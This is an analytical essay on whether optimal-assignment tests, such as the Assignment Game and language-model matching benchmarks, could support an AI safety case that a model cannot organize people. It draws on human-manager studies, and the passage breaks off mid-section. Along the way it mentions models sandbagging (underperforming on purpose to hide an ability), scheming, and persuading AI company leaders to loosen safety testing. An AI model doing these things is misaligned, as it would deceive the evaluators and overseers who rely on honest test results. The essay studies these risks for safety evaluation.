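# What optimal-assignment tests omit from leadership: motivation, legitimacy and workers who misreport their skills

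## What an inability argument would ask of an assignment test

An assignment test presents a management problem as a table in which the rows are workers, the columns are tasks, and each cell gives what that worker produces at that task. The test-taker, a person or an AI system, assigns workers to tasks to make total output as high as possible. The assignment score is the output of the chosen assignment divided by that of the best possible one. A computer can find the best assignment exactly, so scoring takes no judgement. Economists have proposed this skill as a measurable part of leadership, most of which is hard to measure.

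What would a score of 98 percent, or of 60, on the test show about an AI model's ability to organize people? The answer matters for safety because an AI system could do harm through people as well as through computers. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) includes influence over humans in its list of threats, with scenarios ranging from swaying elections to persuading an AI company's leaders to loosen safety testing. A developer who could show with a cheap test that a model is unable to lead anyone would have useful evidence. Someone who wanted to warn the public that a model can lead might use the same test and hope for the opposite result.

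An inability argument and an assignment test would both need to distinguish assigning, persuading and organizing, which people often don't separate in ordinary speech. Suppose a food bank has six volunteers to deliver parcels on Saturdays. Deciding who drives, who packs and who phones the households is assigning. This takes some thought, because the fastest packer may have to drive if nobody else has a licence. Talking a tired volunteer into giving up another Saturday takes persuasive power, the ability to change what a person believes or does by communicating with them. Getting all six to turn up, do their separate parts and come back next month takes organizing power, the ability to get several people to carry out a joint plan and keep at it. A coordinator may assign the jobs perfectly and still fail to get the volunteers to do them.

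The assignment test covers the rota but leaves out three things that can make the rota fail. A volunteer who dislikes driving may claim to be bad at it, which makes the table false. A volunteer in the back room may pack at half speed, and the coordinator cannot simply order effort she cannot see. Any of the six may also ask who put her in charge. Without pay or force, people follow her instructions only while they consider her legitimate, meaning entitled to give them.

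### The standard argument, step by step

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the particular setting where people will use it. A safety case states objectives (such as a ceiling on the yearly probability of a mass-casualty event), arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope in which the case holds. The burden of proof lies with the developer, because reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the case convinces them. The aerospace, nuclear and car industries used safety cases long before AI developers became interested in them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) describes how safety cases have since become more prominent in the policies of leading AI developers and in international research agendas.

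Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the arguments a developer can make into four kinds: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it would not cause one although it could, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. The inability argument is the most demanding about capability, since it has to hold in any setting the system could realistically end up in, including an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, call it the simplest and best understood of the arguments.

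Nobody can safely check whether a model is able to cause a catastrophe by letting it try. Developers therefore use proxy tasks, which are harmless tasks that stand in for the dangerous one. Clymer and colleagues give the standard argument as six claims:

1. A red team (specialists who play the attacker) has identified strategies by which users or the AI system could cause the unacceptable outcome if nobody restricted the system.
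2. The red team has designed proxy tasks such that a system unable to do them is also unable to carry out those strategies.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, that is, after further training aimed at those tasks.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has at them.
5. The system will stay unable for as long as it is in use, even as it learns or as people modify it.
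6. The red team is good enough at finding harmful strategies, compared with the users and the AI systems it is trying to anticipate.

Clymer and colleagues suggest answering 50 percent of a set of questions about bioweapon development correctly as an example of a proxy task for bioweapons. For a system that gathers money and power on its own, they suggest using a web browser to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs.

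An assignment test would do rather well on the third and fourth claims. The main risk for both is that the tester misses an ability the model has, either because the tester prompts it clumsily or because the model underperforms on purpose (sandbagging). The usual remedy is to train the model on examples of good performance and then test it on new problems of the same sort. Balesni and colleagues point out that the examples must come from someone at least as capable as the model, and that the training must reward the methods that work best for that model. Such examples are scarce for most dangerous skills, but a short program can generate as many assignment tables as the tester wants, each with its best answer.

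But if a short program solves the problem, then a model that can write and run programs can solve it too, whatever it scores without tools. Goemans and colleagues expect serious testers to give a model tools and scaffolding, which is software that lets a model plan and act in steps. Someone planning harm would do the same. A low score from a model without tools is therefore weak evidence of inability even at assignment.

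The fifth claim needs a margin of safety. Clymer and colleagues want developers to show that a model fails well short of the dangerous level, for instance by testing it on easier versions of the task. This too looks feasible, because a tester can make assignment problems easier by shrinking the table. Failure on these easier problems would show that the model is far from competent at assigning. Whether it is also far from being able to organize anyone depends on the second claim.

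### When failing the proxy is enough

Goemans and colleagues work out the second claim in most detail, for cyberattacks. They begin with a risk model that specifies an attacker, a means of harm and a target. In their example, a technically minded amateur uses an AI system to find and exploit software weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. They then choose proxy tasks, two sets of hacking puzzles that involve retrieving hidden strings of text. They base the thresholds on what people at various skill levels can do. The AI system must not raise the amateur to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

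They describe proxy tasks as tasks on which performance correlates with the high-level capability. But they require more than correlation for the argument to succeed. The tasks and thresholds are adequate if the system's failure to score above the threshold implies that the risk model is of no concern. Among human managers, people who assign well might also tend to lead well, because both draw on general intelligence or experience. A language model acquires its abilities differently, so there is no guarantee that the two are correlated in it.

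According to Goemans and colleagues, a proxy task could be adequate because it resembles steps that the attacker has to take, or because it predicts success at those steps for some other reason. The threshold needs its own defence, which requires measuring how real people perform. Goemans and colleagues also warn that a developer with a product to release has an incentive to pick tasks at which the model happens to do badly.

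The threshold would be hard to set for an assignment test. A score of 70 percent means that the group produces 70 percent of what it could have produced. That is poor management, but the group may still be able to do damage. A developer could call the score reassuring only after learning how much output the harmful plan requires, and the table doesn't include that information.

### Necessary and sufficient

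The inability argument depends on the adequacy condition that a system which doesn't score above the threshold on the assignment test could not do serious harm by organizing people. Equivalently, any system able to do the harm would pass the test, so assignment skill must be necessary for the harm. A low score is useful to the developer if this condition holds and close to useless otherwise.

A high score does not support an inability claim. It could support a warning, but only given a different premise, "if *A*, then *D*", which makes assignment skill sufficient for dangerous organizing power. Neither this premise nor the one an inability claim needs follows from the other, so the test might be useful only for reassurance, only for warning, or for neither.

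Real evidence comes in degrees, and Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the all-or-nothing claims in their template are a simplification. Bayes' rule gives the graded version:

P(*D* | fail) = P(fail | *D*) × P(*D*) / P(fail)

Suppose reviewers start with a 10 percent chance that a model has dangerous organizing power. They expect half of all comparable models to fail the assignment test, including one in five dangerous organizers. A failed test then lowers the chance to 0.2 × 0.1 / 0.5, or 4 percent, and a passed test raises it to 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.5, or 16 percent, so neither result settles much. A failed test would lower the chance to zero only if no dangerous organizer could fail it, which is the adequacy condition.

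An AI system might not need assignment skill to carry out a harmful plan. It could leave the matching to software or a human accomplice, or let people choose their own tasks, as volunteers often do. Some harmful plans also need many people doing much the same thing, which leaves little to match. A defender of the test could reply that the worst plans are complicated and would fail if people were badly misassigned, because a chemist has to do the chemistry and a driver the driving. That seems right for those plans, but the need for assignment skill would then vary by plan, and the developer would have to argue it for each one.

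Google DeepMind has published an inability case that rests on a necessity claim. It concerns whether the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause severe harm by scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes the argument that a model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness, meaning a grasp of its own circumstances, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, according to its results on proxy tasks. The argument is valid in form because a harm that requires several abilities together is ruled out if any one of them is missing.

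The weakest part of the argument is its claim that collective action needs a good assignment of tasks. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) records surprise at an argument of this form, because it came without proof that every path to harm requires stealth and situational awareness. The remedy in that case was to go through the risk pathways one by one and add controls. Stealth is a far more natural requirement for covert action than good task assignment is for collective action, so a developer who relied on the assignment score should expect stronger objections from reviewers.

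The three omissions make the sufficiency claim look even weaker. Clymer and colleagues remark that developers can easily show that a system has a dangerous capability by having it succeed at an array of proxy tasks. This holds only if the tasks together come close to the real task. Designers of an inability test have good reason to choose easier tasks, so that failure is strong evidence of inability, but this makes success weak evidence of capability. Answering half of a set of bioweapon questions correctly, for example, is much easier than making a weapon.

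Balesni and colleagues give another reason for caution in either direction. They describe a capability test as resting on a graph of which abilities depend on which. The graph must include every relevant ability, the tasks must cover the graph, and each task must be realistic enough to predict behaviour in use. They say realism is especially hard to achieve for tasks that involve humans or large systems, or that run for a long time. Organizing people has all of these features. In an assignment test, the workers are numbers in a table and do not respond. The test covers only one ability in the graph, and how the others depend on it must be established empirically.

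### What developers test for now

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets "critical capability levels", which Google defines as the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to cause severe harm along the main foreseeable paths. Google considers a model's risk acceptable if it reaches none of these levels and none of the lower "tracked" ones. This is an inability argument, and it holds only if the levels are necessary for the harm and the list of paths is good enough.

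The domains are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and machine-learning research together with misalignment. Harmful manipulation is the closest to the present subject. A model reaches that level when its interactions with people can systematically and substantially change their beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, in ways that could reasonably result in severe harm. Google calls the level exploratory. In research published in March, Google DeepMind (2026) measured participants' attitudes, randomly assigned them to an AI system or a comparison without AI, and then measured their attitudes and behaviour. This tests persuasive power, but the framework has no level for getting a group to act together. Its highest research level concerns whether a model can do the work of any team of Google's AI researchers, not whether it can lead one.

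OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has even less on the subject. It tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework, saying that persuasion risks do not fit its criteria, which include a narrow definition of severe harm. Of the five further research categories, only long-range autonomy touches on handling people, with a bracketed mention of social engineering, which means deceiving someone into giving access or help. OpenAI will track a capability only if tests can closely follow the potential for severe harm and if the harm was out of reach without frontier AI. An assignment test is easy to run, but the question of adequacy arises again, because the test may not closely follow any harm. People have also long organized one another to do harm without AI, so the second criterion might exclude the whole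 subject.

Neither framework contains an evaluation of whether a model can coordinate people, though other developers' policies, or the system cards that developers publish with individual models, may contain one. A developer who wanted to use an assignment score in a safety case therefore could not borrow a threshold from Google's framework or from this version of OpenAI's. The developer would first need a risk model that specifies who organizes whom, to do what, and which part of that fails if the tasks go to the wrong people.

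## Setting and scoring the assignment test

Suppose a developer has written the risk model and still wants to include an assignment score in the safety case. The score will depend on the AI model's ability, how the tester poses the problem and which scale the tester uses to score the answer. An example with three workers and three tasks shows this. The table gives each worker's daily output, in units, at each task.

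| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Ben | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Cy | 5 | 6 | 5 |

Each worker does exactly one task, and somebody has to do every task. Write *y*ᵢⱼ for the output of worker *i* at task *j*, and let *x*ᵢⱼ be 1 if worker *i* does task *j* and 0 if not. The assignment problem is to choose the *x*ᵢⱼ so as to

maximize Σᵢ Σⱼ *y*ᵢⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ

subject to Σⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ = 1 for every worker *i*, and Σᵢ *x*ᵢⱼ = 1 for every task *j*.

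The best matching puts Ana on task 2, Ben on task 1 and Cy on task 3, for 7 + 8 + 5 = 20 units. Ana is better than Ben at both tasks, but she goes to task 2 because she is three units better there and only one unit better at task 1. Economists say that Ben has the comparative advantage in task 1, because using him there gives up the 4 units he could have produced at task 2, while using Ana would give up 7.

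### Why a computer can find the best matching

With three workers, a manager can add up each of the six possible matchings. The number grows very fast, to 3,628,800 with ten workers and more than two billion billion with twenty.

A manager can find the best assignment without checking every possible one. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2023) point out in *Allocative Skill* that when the manager knows everyone's productivity, the problem is a linear programme, a result they credit to Koopmans and Beckmann in 1957. In a linear programme, the goal and all the constraints are weighted sums, and computers solve such problems quickly. Requiring each worker to do one whole task doesn't make the problem hard, as whole-number requirements do in many problems, because even if workers could split their day between tasks, there would always be a best plan in which nobody did.

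The standard method is the Hungarian algorithm. It can be pictured as charging a fee for each task and raising the fee on tasks that too many workers want. Each worker wants the task for which their output minus the fee is highest.

1. With no fees, Ana and Ben both want task 1, and Cy wants task 2.
2. The fee on task 1 rises to 2. Ana is now left with 7 units at either task 1 or task 2, so she is indifferent between them. But all three workers still want only tasks 1 and 2.
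3. Both fees rise by one unit, to 3 on task 1 and 1 on task 2. Cy is now left with 5 units at either task 2 or task 3. Ben can take task 1, Ana task 2 and Cy task 3, and nobody would do better elsewhere.

The fees also prove that 20 is the maximum. After fees, Ana keeps at most 6 units and Ben and Cy at most 5 each, for a total of at most 16. The fees total 4 in every matching because somebody does every task, so no matching can produce more than 16 + 4 = 20 units.

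*Self-Resource Allocation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the algorithm's running time as proportional to *n*³, where *n* is the number of workers. Doubling the workforce makes the calculation take about eight times as long, but the number of possible matchings grows far more. The paper also describes a more general problem, in which tasks break down into subtasks and the whole job has a time limit. No known method solves that problem quickly in every case. The assignment test has an exact answer key only because each worker does one task and the total output is the sum of the workers' outputs.

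### The same answer on different scales

A manager who always takes the largest number left in the table puts Ana on task 1 for 9 units and Cy on task 2 for 6. Ben gets task 3, for 2 units. The total is 17, so the assignment score is 17/20, or 85 percent.

That sounds respectable until one asks what a guesser would get. The average over all six matchings is 16.3 units, so drawing names from a hat would score 82 percent on average. A tester can take this into account by setting chance at 0 and the best matching at 1:

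(output − average output) / (best output − average output) = (17 − 16.3) / (20 − 16.3) = 0.18

A tester could also score the worst matching as zero, which is more generous. The next table shows all six matchings on the three scales.

| Tasks of Ana, Ben, Cy | Output | Assignment score | Chance = 0, best = 1 | Worst = 0, best = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 3 | 20 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 18 | 90% | 0.45 | 0.75 |
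| 1, 3, 2 | 17 | 85% | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 17 | 85% | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 14 | 70% | −0.64 | 0.25 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 12 | 60% | −1.18 | 0.00 |

The worst possible assignment for this table scores 60 percent, and somebody who guessed would on average score above a pass mark of 80 percent. The assignment score can also change when the manager's skill has not. If every worker produced ten more units at every task, the best total would be 50 and the same mistake would give 47, a score of 94 percent. On the scale from chance to best, the score would still be 0.18.

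Goemans and colleagues worried that developers might pick tasks at which a model does badly. With an assignment test, a developer could keep the task and make the same answers look competent or incompetent by choosing the scale or adding a constant to the table.

The assignment score measures how much gets done, so it is more useful when a harmful plan needs a certain amount of output. The scale from chance to best measures how much the manager's choices contributed, so it is the better measure of skill. Readers can work out both if the tester publishes the chosen matching's output, the average output and the best output.

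### The Assignment Game

Assigning three workers to three tasks is easy with a pencil and plenty of time. In *Economic Decision-Making Skill Predicts Income in Two Countries*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) designed the Assignment Game as a test that people would find hard because their attention is limited.

In their model, attention is an input that a manager has to pay for. The manager starts with vague beliefs about who is good at what and can improve them by looking harder, although each further bit of attention helps less than the one before. The manager chooses the attention strategy *Q* that maximizes

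*f*(*Q*) − *c* × *K*(*Q*)

where *f*(*Q*) is the expected output, *K*(*Q*) is the amount of attention the strategy takes, and *c* is what a unit of attention costs this particular manager. Skill is defined as α = 1/*c*. A manager who pays no attention does as well as a guesser, and a manager with free attention always finds the best matching.

Under some further assumptions (the workers look alike beforehand, and attention costs take a standard form from information theory) the model predicts how often a manager will choose each matching. The probability of choosing matching *a*, which produces *y*(*a*) units, is

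P(*a*) = exp(α *y*(*a*)) / Σ_b exp(α *y*(*b*))

where the sum runs over all possible matchings *b*. For Ana, Ben and Cy, a manager with α = 0 picks each of the six matchings equally often. With α = 0.5 the manager finds the best one 53 percent of the time and gets 18.7 units on average, and with α = 2 the manager finds it 98 percent of the time. Mistakes that cost little output are more common than expensive ones.

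In the game, each problem has three or four fictional workers and the same number of tasks. Participants learn that the workers "have good days and bad days" and that they should work out the averages. The screen first shows one worker's output for one day at a time, for two seconds each. It then shows each day again for three seconds, with all the workers side by side. Participants can make or change assignments at any point, and they have ten seconds to finish after the figures disappear. The labels are generic (worker 1, task A), so nobody gains from knowing a particular trade.

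Participants earn points for the average output of each worker at the assigned task. Caplin and colleagues set a floor and a ceiling for each problem. In their text they describe the floor as the lowest possible score, but in their worked example they describe it as the average over all matchings. The choice of floor affects how good an answer looks. In the example, the best total is 18, the average is 15, and the participant's answer produces 16, which is 89 percent of the best total but only a third of the way from the average to the best.

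The researchers gave the game to two groups of working people aged 25 to 55. The American group was 1,008 full-time workers recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research studies. They solved 16 problems and took tests of IQ, numeracy and cognitive reflection (resisting a tempting wrong answer), with bonuses for good performance. In Denmark the researchers invited 50,500 randomly chosen people through the government's mail system. Only 6.5 percent responded, but the researchers could link their answers to official earnings records. The final Danish sample of 2,297 people solved five problems each. Both groups were better educated than the populations they came from.

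Scoring one standard deviation higher on the game was associated with earning $6,006 more a year in the United States, about 8 percent of average pay, and $3,694 more in Denmark, about 6 percent. In the American sample, the association hardly changed when the researchers controlled for the other tests as well as for education and demographics. It was also larger than the association between IQ and pay, though in many of their comparisons the researchers could not rule out that the two were equally strong. The association was stronger in jobs that involve many decisions and absent in jobs that involve few.

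These are averages over large groups. By itself, the score accounted for less than 2 percent of the variation in earnings in the United States and about 1 percent in Denmark, so it is a poor guide to what any one person earns. Earnings are also not a direct measure of leadership. *Allocative Skill* lists leadership and social skills among the parts of management that the game does not capture, and the earnings results do not show whether the score predicts how well a manager's team performs.

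The participants' most common mistake was to take a shortcut, choosing the best task for worker 1, then the best remaining task for worker 2, and so on, without revising earlier choices. In problems with three workers, 52 percent of answers were optimal and 18 percent followed the shortcut, while the four other wrong answers averaged 7.5 percent each. These figures exclude two problems in which the shortcut gives the best answer. With Ana, Ben and Cy, the shortcut yields 18 units, or 90 percent.

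Among participants who did not use the shortcut, each standard deviation in score was associated with about $10,500 more in annual income. Among those who used it four or more times, the researchers found no significant link between score and income. Two people with the same total may therefore have used different methods, only one of which seems to go with success outside the test. The same could be true of AI systems, so a tester should look at which wrong answers a model gives as well as its average score.

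### How language models do

A language model doesn't face the conditions that make the game hard for people. It can reread a table in its prompt any number of times, and no figure disappears after two seconds. A good score from a model therefore mostly reflects arithmetic and search. It is weak evidence of the skill that Caplin and colleagues set out to measure, which is using scarce attention well.

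Amayuelas and colleagues ran the simplest version of the test. They filled square tables with random costs, asked six language models for the matching with the lowest total cost, and compared the answers with those of the Hungarian algorithm. Minimizing cost is the same problem as maximizing output with the signs reversed. They recorded how often an answer was valid, meaning that no agent had two tasks and no task went undone, and how often it was optimal. Larger models generally did better on both measures but cost more to run.

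Their accuracy measure is much stricter than an assignment score. An answer counts only if it is identical to the algorithm's, so matchings that produce 18 units and 12 units would both count as failures. If two matchings tied for best, one of them would also fail. The researchers used another language model to mark the answers, which adds some error, and they capped the length of each response, which may have hurt any model that tried to work through the algorithm step by step. The models are old, the best known being GPT-4o, so the experiment is more useful as a design than as a measure of what AI can do today.

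The same researchers then had models run a simulated kitchen in which orders keep arriving and expire if nobody finishes them in time. This task has no answer key, so the researchers counted completed orders and the cost of running the models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 98 orders for about $27 when it dictated every action of six agents. When it wrote only the general plan and left the actions to six copies of a cheaper model, they completed 77 orders for about $16. Which approach is better management depends on how much an order is worth. An assignment score leaves out the cost of managing, so it doesn't reflect this tradeoff.

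Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, tested more recent models, released between May 2024 and November 2025. In their scheduling benchmark a model matches workers to tasks without knowing who prefers what. It has 100 attempts. After each one it learns of one or more "blocking pairs", meaning a worker and a task that both rank each other above what the matching gives them. The aim is a stable matching, which has no blocking pairs. The researchers scored the final matching as

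1 − (blocking pairs in the final matching) / (average number of blocking pairs in a random matching)

This is a scale from chance to best, multiplied by 100 in the results below. Each figure is an average over twelve problems.

| Model | 10 workers | 20 workers | 50 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.4 | −4.5 | 3.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100.0 | 69.4 | 36.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0 | 67.4 | 45.7 |
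| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 100.0 | 100.0 | 86.1 |
| GPT-5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 90.5 |

With 50 workers, GPT-4o scored barely better than chance. GPT-5 came close to the maximum, although it did not find a fully stable matching in any of the twelve largest problems. Part of the difference seems to come from how well the models learned from feedback. Lower-scoring models tended to propose matchings that still had a blocking pair they had already been told about more often than higher-scoring models did. Scores on the largest problems rose by about 50 points per year of release date. The newest model tested came out in November 2025, so these figures probably understate what current models can do.

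These scores can't be read as assignment scores, because a stable matching may not produce the most output. Suppose we rank the tasks for each of the three workers, and the workers for each task, by output. Ana and task 1 are then each other's first choice, so the highest-output matching, which puts Ana on task 2, has a blocking pair. The only stable matching is Ana on task 1, Cy on task 2 and Ben on task 3. It produces 17 units, the same as the manager who kept taking the largest number got. A model with a perfect scheduling score could therefore have an assignment score of 85 percent.

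Another test by Fish and colleagues, called Efficiency versus Equality, is closer to the assignment problem. In each of 30 rounds, the model gives four tasks of different sizes to four workers, the best of whom is 19 times as productive as the worst. Revenue from a task is its size times the worker's productivity, and the worker's pay depends only on the task's size. The company therefore earns most if the most productive worker always gets the largest task, but the workers then earn very different amounts. Sharing the work equally reduces revenue by about 30 percent.

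The researchers first checked whether models could pursue one goal at a time. Their competency score averages how well a model maximized revenue when told to and how well it equalized pay when told to. Fifteen of the sixteen models scored at least 0.92, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.71. The high scores are less impressive than they look because, once a model has learned the workers' productivities, it only needs to rank workers and tasks and pair them in order. The problem therefore has none of the difficulty of the Ana and Ben example. The researchers report that simple greedy rules also score above 0.9. Random assignment would also give everyone an equal share of the work on average, and would therefore earn about 70 percent of the maximum revenue.

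When the models were told to pursue both equality and efficiency, with no guidance on how to weigh them, GPT-4.1 scored 0.00 and GPT-5 scored 0.23 on a scale from 0 (full equality) to 1 (full efficiency). Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the only model that leaned towards efficiency, at 0.69. GPT-5's competency score of 0.98 shows that it could assign for output, but it mostly favoured equality when given both goals.

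In a safety case, a tester who looked only at output could conclude that a model can't assign workers well when it is instead favoring equal pay. To avoid this, the tester can give the model a single goal in a separate run, as Fish and colleagues did. That helps if the model follows the instruction, but not if it underperforms on purpose.

### With and without a solver

These scores don't measure how well a model would do with ordinary software. The agents in *EconEvals* could take notes between attempts but could not run code, although Fish and colleagues mention a Python interpreter as a tool that future tests might add. Free Python libraries can solve the assignment problem in one line of code. A model that recognizes the problem and can run that code will score 100 percent on a table of any reasonable size, though it may score far lower without tools. A model with such tools could probably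 solve the scheduling benchmark too, since efficient algorithms can find a stable matching from blocking pairs alone.

The two scores differ because of tool access. The score without tools shows how well the model can search and calculate in its own text, but an argument that the model can't do the task has to rest on the score with tools, and with tools the test is close to trivial. A tester could make it harder by withholding the table and supplying emails, shift records and complaints from which the model has to build one. This would be a better test of management, but the results would be harder to interpret, because a wrong matching could come from a misread email as easily as from poor assignment.

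### What the set-up takes for granted

Every version of the test that has an exact answer assumes that the skill figures are true. The Assignment Game comes nearest to relaxing this assumption, because its workers have good and bad days. That variation isn't deliberate and averages out over time, so a manager who watches for longer gets a more accurate picture of each worker's skills. But when a worker misreports his skills to get a particular task, the errors don't average out.

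The tests also assume fixed effort. Ana produces 7 units at task 2 whether or not anyone is watching and whatever she thinks of the job. In Efficiency versus Equality, a model can give one worker several times another's pay for 30 rounds, and the lower-paid worker will be as productive at the end as at the start. Because effort is fixed, a manager also can't score higher by getting people to work harder.

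Finally, the workers always do the tasks the manager assigns them. The scheduling benchmark gives its workers preferences, but a worker who would rather be elsewhere only adds to a count of blocking pairs and still does the assigned task. The best matching for Ana, Ben and Cy moves Ana to task 2, even though she is the best of the three at task 1. The total of 20 units depends on her agreeing to this and working as hard at task 2 as the table assumes.

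## Checking the score against the results of real teams

The earnings results don't show whether people who do well at the Assignment Game lead better teams. A team's results alone don't show this either, because a company may give its best manager the best workers. Researchers can get around this problem by randomly assigning the same manager to several teams and checking whether those teams all do well. In *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?*, Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2025) did this in a laboratory and then looked for the same pattern in a chain of grocery stores. The researchers included two of the Assignment Game's designers, Ben Weidmann and David Deming. The working paper has the detailed figures, and the version in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* (Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, 2026) gives the same main result for the stores.

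### Each manager in four teams

The laboratory experiment involved 555 students from the University of Essex's volunteer pool, with an average age of 25. Each student was either a manager or a worker throughout. Over four rounds they formed 728 teams of one manager and two workers, and each manager led a different random team in each round.

Everyone first took solo tests with numerical, spatial and analytical problems. The teams then had eight minutes, including two short breaks, to solve problems of the same three kinds, which the researchers call modules. Each person, including the manager, worked at a separate computer. The manager decided who worked on which module and could move people at any time. Teams gained a point for each correct answer and lost half a point for each wrong one. A team's final score was its lowest module score, so a team with 12, 10 and 3 points scored 3.

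The manager's screen showed the team's score but not which module was keeping it low. Workers could see the score of the module they were working on. Managers therefore had to ask where help was needed, but many got absorbed in their own problems instead.

This differs from the assignment problem, which maximizes total output. Suppose one worker produces 10 units at task 1 and 4 at task 2, and another produces 7 and 3. Putting the first worker on task 1 gives the higher total, 13 against 11, but the lower of the two outputs is then 3 instead of 4. Weidmann and colleagues considered scoring teams by total correct answers but decided against it. Under that rule, one strong member could earn the team a high score, and a manager would have little left to do after finding a good allocation.

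To isolate the manager's part in the result, the researchers predicted each team's score from its members' solo tests:

*G* = γ_M *X*_M + γ_W *X*_W + ε

Here *G* is the team's score, *X*_M is the manager's own skill at the problems, *X*_W is the workers' skill, and the two γs are weights estimated from the data. ε is how much better or worse the team did than expected from its members' skills. In a single team, ε could reflect luck or two people who happen to work well together. The manager contribution is the average of ε over a manager's four teams.

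A manager one standard deviation (SD) above average raised a team's score by 0.22 SD beyond what the members' skills predicted, or by 0.28 SD if the manager's own problem-solving is included. Workers who were one SD more skilled raised the score by 0.27 SD, so the manager's quality mattered about as much as the two workers' skill. A manager's results in any three rounds also helped predict how their team would do in the fourth.

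### The case for the test

Well before they came to the laboratory, participants played the Assignment Game and took two other tests. One used pattern puzzles to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The other measured emotional perceptiveness by asking people to name the emotion in a photograph of someone's eyes.

A lottery picked the managers in about half the sessions. In the others, the job went to the people who had said they most wanted it. The lottery sessions are a fairer test of the game because they include managers who would never have applied. Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. The main correlations with manager contribution were as follows.

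| Measure | 90 lottery managers | 96 self-promoted managers |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment Game | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Emotional perceptiveness | −0.02 | 0.19 |
| Extraversion (self-reported) | −0.07 | −0.23 |
| Political skill (self-reported) | −0.04 | −0.24 |

Among managers chosen by lottery, only scores on the game and the intelligence test had a statistically significant correlation with the manager's contribution to team performance. Age, sex, work experience and appetite for risk did not. The published paper, as quoted by the trade publication HR Dive, still names the skills measured by these two tests as the only strong predictors. It is impressive that a numerical game people play alone for about 15 minutes could predict anything about how teams of strangers would later perform under them.

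The researchers also looked at managers' first assignments. Before the clock started, managers could see each member's solo scores, and in 90 percent of teams they put one person on each module. That leaves six possible matchings, as with Ana, Ben and Cy. Teams whose managers always began with the matching that fits comparative advantage scored 0.50 SD higher than teams whose managers never did. This difference is more than twice the effect of having a manager one SD above average, but it compares the two extremes. It may also partly reflect those managers' skill at other parts of the job, since the experiment randomized who managed whom but not the quality of the first matching.

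The grocery stores provide the best evidence from outside the laboratory. Weidmann and colleagues gave a Spanish version of the game to 225 store managers at a large South American retailer. Headquarters moves managers between stores, so the researchers could estimate each manager's effect on monthly sales separately from the store's. By this estimate, a manager one SD above average raises a store's annual sales by 25 percent, or $4.1 million. In the 94 cases usable for the comparison, managers who scored one SD higher on the game were on average 0.19 SD better at raising sales, a difference worth about $794,000 per store each year.

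The intelligence test predicted as well as the game in the laboratory, but it did not predict store performance. This suggests that the game measures something useful that an ordinary intelligence test misses. Higher emotional perceptiveness tended to go with slightly worse store performance.

The game score accounts for only a small part of the differences in store managers' performance. A regression with the game score explained 17.7 percent of the variation, and one with the intelligence score explained 14.5 percent. Intelligence had almost no relation to performance, so most of both figures must come from the controls the two regressions share, and the game itself seems to add about three percentage points. The retailer also didn't move its managers at random. Weidmann and colleagues found no sign that the moves followed trends in a store's sales, but they describe the assumptions behind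 the estimates as very demanding.

The researchers also found LinkedIn job histories for 73 of the laboratory managers. Managers whose contribution was one SD higher had, on average, 0.16 more promotions a year, compared with a mean of 0.25. Those whose game score was one SD higher had 0.10 more. When the researchers entered both measures in one regression, together with the other tests, demographics and personality, the difference was 0.15 for contribution and 0.01 for the game. The sample is too small to show that the game adds nothing, but the result does suggest that seeing someone lead a few teams is more informative than the game. Promotion is also a rough measure of leadership, especially as the researchers counted a move to a similar job in a richer country as a promotion.

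### Managers who wanted the job

Among the managers who had asked to be in charge, scores on the game correlated with contribution at only 0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Their teams scored about 0.1 SD lower than the lottery managers' teams, though the estimate is noisy. These managers tended to overrate their own performance, and those who described themselves as outgoing or politically skilled contributed less.

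The data can't support the conclusion that the game works for reluctant leaders and fails for eager ones, because with samples of 90 and 96 a gap between 0.23 and 0.10 could easily arise by chance. The 0.23 is also imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.42, and it comes from an exploratory table of 13 characteristics with no correction for multiple comparisons. Within the lottery group, it is also less certain that managers have an effect at all. One estimate there was 0.18 SD with a p-value of 0.19, meaning that an estimate at least that large would turn up about one time in five if managers made no difference.

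A person using the game to select managers would still want to know which of the two groups their candidates resemble. Most leaders volunteered or agreed to lead, so the lower figure may be closer to what an employer would see. It is harder to say which group an AI model resembles, since a developer or user gives it the role and it may have no preference about leading.

### What the good managers did

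Weidmann and colleagues built three measures of each manager's behaviour to see how much good matching mattered compared with the rest of the manager's work.

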